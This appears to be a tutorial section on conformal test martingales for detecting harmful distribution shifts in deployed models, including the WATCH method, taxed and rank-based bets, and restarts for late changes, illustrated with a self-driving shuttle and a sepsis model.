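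A martingale measures evidence of change, and Podkopaev and Ramdas show in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) that these tests don't generally distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They can also miss a harmful change, especially one present from the first observation. If a shuttle calibrated in summer starts work in winter and the test compares winter frames only with each other, those frames are exchangeable and the total doesn't tend to grow. In one experiment where the shift came a little later, still only a small fraction of the martingales detected it, although it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Putting the calibration frames at the start of the sequence, as in the wine test, at least lets the test compare the new conditions with the old ones.

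A score also has to retain the information that matters. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) trains image features so that a martingale detects no change in them, which helps robots ignore irrelevant differences such as the colour of a table. Using such features in a monitor would be dangerous if the discarded details affected safety.

### WATCH

The shuttle's engineers want a test that tolerates harmless changes in the inputs but still responds when the model can no longer be trusted. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) build one in *WATCH* by applying the weights from weighted conformal prediction to the p-values. When fog becomes more common, a new foggy frame then looks unusual only if its score is high compared with the scores expected under the new mix of conditions.

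The system works like this:

1. A main martingale uses the scores of true labels, at first without weights. A second martingale uses only the inputs, through their distance from earlier examples.
2. When the second total passes a threshold, the system fixes the reference set and starts estimating the weights with a classifier, which it keeps updating.
3. The main martingale continues with weighted p-values, and the prediction sets use the same weights.
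4. If the main total still passes its own threshold, the system raises an alarm.

Comparing the two totals can suggest a cause. If only the input total grows, that indicates a covariate shift that the weights can handle. If both grow, that indicates a covariate shift too severe for the weights. If only the main total grows, that indicates concept shift. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A modest rise in young patients, for whom the model predicts well, is a harmless covariate shift. A patient population much older than the one in the training data is a severe covariate shift, and the arrival of a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children is a concept shift.

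They tested the harmless case on data from a US medical spending survey, with a change after 500 of 3,000 observations. Coverage of ordinary 90% intervals rose after the change, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. The weighted version kept coverage on target with narrower intervals and raised no alarm. On CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness, the ordinary test reacted quickly to a very mild change. The weighted test raised no alarm for mild and medium changes but did for the strongest.

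For harmful concept shifts, they compared detection delays with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which directly tests whether the miss rate has risen. Each entry is the average delay over 200 runs, measured in observations.

| Dataset | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Miss-rate test, same limit | WATCH, false alarms at least 20,000 apart on average | Miss-rate test, same limit |
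|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected the shifts at least three times as fast under the stricter limit, but the two methods were nearly equal in speed on two of the three datasets under the weaker one. The ordinary martingale detected these shifts as quickly as the weighted one, so the weights improve how harmless changes are handled, not detection speed.

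The first four versions of the paper wrongly stated that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct. Ville's inequality needs that independence here. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three observations, in which every p-value is uniform but the third depends on the second. The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The condition holds automatically in the covariate-shift setting of the experiments, so the error does not affect the practical results. It could fail for a shuttle that slows down after a doubtful frame, because the next frame then depends on which frame came last.

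The 1% limit also assumes correct weights, so an alarm from the main martingale can mean that the classifier estimated them badly, which is a serious possibility with camera images. The diagnosis is also tentative, because a low input total may only mean that the distance score is insensitive to the change. If snow changes both the images and their meaning, the rule attributes the alarm to the images alone.

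### When new data enter the reference pool

In the ordinary test, each new frame joins the pool that later frames are ranked against. After a change, frames from the new conditions fill the pool and make later frames like them look normal, an effect called contamination.

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 dry frames and every snowy frame scores higher than all of them. The first snowy frame has a p-value close to zero. After 1,000 snowy frames, half the pool is snowy, and a typical new snowy frame has a p-value of about 0.25. As the snow continues, the typical p-value rises towards 0.5 and the evidence stops accumulating. A change this large would trigger an alarm within about a dozen frames, but a subtler one might come to look normal before it triggered one. In one of the wine tests, the total stopped growing for this reason.

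Comparing new frames only with the original reference set makes their p-values dependent, because they all share that set's random errors. If 100 reference frames happen to have slightly high scores, new p-values might average 0.53 instead of 0.50 indefinitely. A gambler who noticed this and made small bets on large p-values would typically turn a stake of 1 into 100 after about 850 frames, even though conditions had not changed.

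Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, solve this by taxing each bet. Apart from a scaling constant, the multiplier is

$$1+\eta(p-0.5)-|\eta|\,\epsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is the size and direction of the bet and $\epsilon$ is a limit on the error in the reference ranks. With $n$ reference frames, a standard choice is $\epsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, which holds with probability $1-\delta$. For δ at 10%, the tax is 0.039 with 1,000 frames and 0.12 with 100. The average p-value has to differ from 0.5 by more than this before the gambler can profit.

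The false-alarm limit α now holds only for reference sets whose error stays below $\epsilon$. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, as in the synthetic experiments, the proven limit on the overall chance of a false alarm is 14.5%. In tests on damaged ImageNet photographs, the method detected the damage faster than the ordinary martingale did when there were 500 or more reference images, but not when there were 100.

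Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found a way to avoid the tax. The $n$ reference scores divide the number line into $n+1$ slots. If nothing has changed, the chance that the next score lands in slot $j$ is exactly

$$\frac{1+\text{number of earlier new scores in slot } j}{n+t},$$

where $t$ counts the new scores, including the next one. With four reference scores, each of the five slots starts with a chance of 1/5. After one score lands in the top slot, that slot's chance rises to 2/6, because the landing suggests that the slot is wide. A gambler who bets against these probabilities plays a fair game, so Ville's inequality applies without the extra δ.

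The benefit is largest with small reference sets. On heavily damaged CIFAR-10 images with 50 reference images, this method detected the change within 20 images in 80% of trials. The ordinary martingale needed 40 images to reach that rate, and the taxed one needed 94. With 20 reference images, this method needed 28 and the ordinary martingale needed 176, while the taxed one didn't reach 80% within 5,000.

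Kuang and Xia also found that tests that bet only on whether p-values are high or low on average can miss a change in spread. If scores become more spread out in both directions, their average rank doesn't move. When the standard deviation of normally distributed scores rose by half, such tests almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations. A bet on whether scores fall near the middle or the extremes detected it almost every time, and splitting the stake between the two kinds of bet kept most of the advantage of each. MAPIE's guide *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* describes two strategies available in the open-source library. One reacts mainly to an excess of small p-values. The other estimates the whole distribution of p-values and responds to more kinds of change, but needs a warm-up period.

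The image experiments in both papers used the entropy of the network's probabilities as the score. Entropy can be computed without labels, but it can be low even when the network is wrong, so the shuttle's engineers should also monitor the distance score.

### Changes that come late

A fixed reference set prevents contamination but doesn't stop the gambler's losses during a long normal period. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) measured the effect on detection delay by running Shaer and colleagues' test on simulated scores whose average rose by one standard deviation. The median delay was 24 observations when the change came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

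Their remedy, published in October 2026, divides the initial money among gamblers who start betting at different times. Each keeps its share untouched until then. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing, and if its bets succeed, its winnings soon make up most of the total. The shares add up to one, so the combined game is still fair or unfavourable and the false-alarm limit still holds. Later starters get smaller shares, but the shares shrink slowly enough to leave them a useful amount to bet.

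The delay now grows with the logarithm of the normal period instead of in proportion to it. On the simulated data, it rose by two to four observations each time the normal period became 2.7 times as long. Liu and colleagues prove that some growth is unavoidable for any test that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas reach the same logarithmic rate for martingales with a growing pool. In one of their simulations, restarting cut the delay after the changes that came latest by a factor of about 350.

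When the change came at the latest times tested, the new fixed-reference method detected it two to five times as fast as the earlier one. With 1,000 reference images and a change after 8,000 clean ImageNet photographs, its median delay was 51 damaged images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. When a simulated change came after 4,000 normal observations, the new method detected 90% of cases within 72 observations, while the earlier one needed 245. For the shuttle, at 40 laps a day, that is less than two days instead of about six. The new method still has the tax on bets, so it can't reliably detect a change too small to overcome that tax.

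### Reading both alarms together

Even the fastest of these tests needs many observations. With the simple bet, one frame can multiply the total by at most 1.5, so a single deer will never set off the stream alarm. The prediction set and the distance check on each image have to handle cases like that, because the stream test is meant for lasting changes such as a new season.

| Current set | Stream test | Likely situation | Response |
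|---|---|---|---|
| One label | No alarm | Ordinary driving | Drive on, subject to the distance check |
| Several labels or none | No alarm | A difficult frame | Slow down or stop, and ask the operator if the answer would change the action |
| One label | Alarm | Possibly confident errors in new conditions | Lower the speed limit on the whole loop and stop treating singletons as permission |
| Several labels or none | Alarm | New conditions that also confuse the network | Stop, and suspend the service if it keeps happening |

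The third row is the most dangerous combination because every individual frame looks fine. An alarm there should lead to a quick check of coverage. If the engineers label 50 randomly chosen recent frames, they should expect about 2.5 misses at 95% coverage. Seven or more misses would occur only about 1% of the time at that coverage, but about 90% of the time if coverage had fallen to 80%.

If coverage has not fallen, the change is probably harmless for now, and the shuttle can return to normal speed while the engineers collect a new reference set. If coverage has fallen and the inputs have changed, weights on the inputs may restore coverage until enough new labels are available. If only the test on true labels detected a change, those weights are unlikely to help, and the engineers need to recalibrate on new labels or retrain the network.

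If a team tests inputs and labels separately, with a threshold of 100 for each, the chance that either test ever gives a false alarm is at most 2%. Raising both thresholds to 200 lowers that limit to 1%, the same as for a single test with a threshold of 100. Each restart after a repair begins a new test with its own false-alarm allowance, so a team that restarts four times a year should plan for four allowances.
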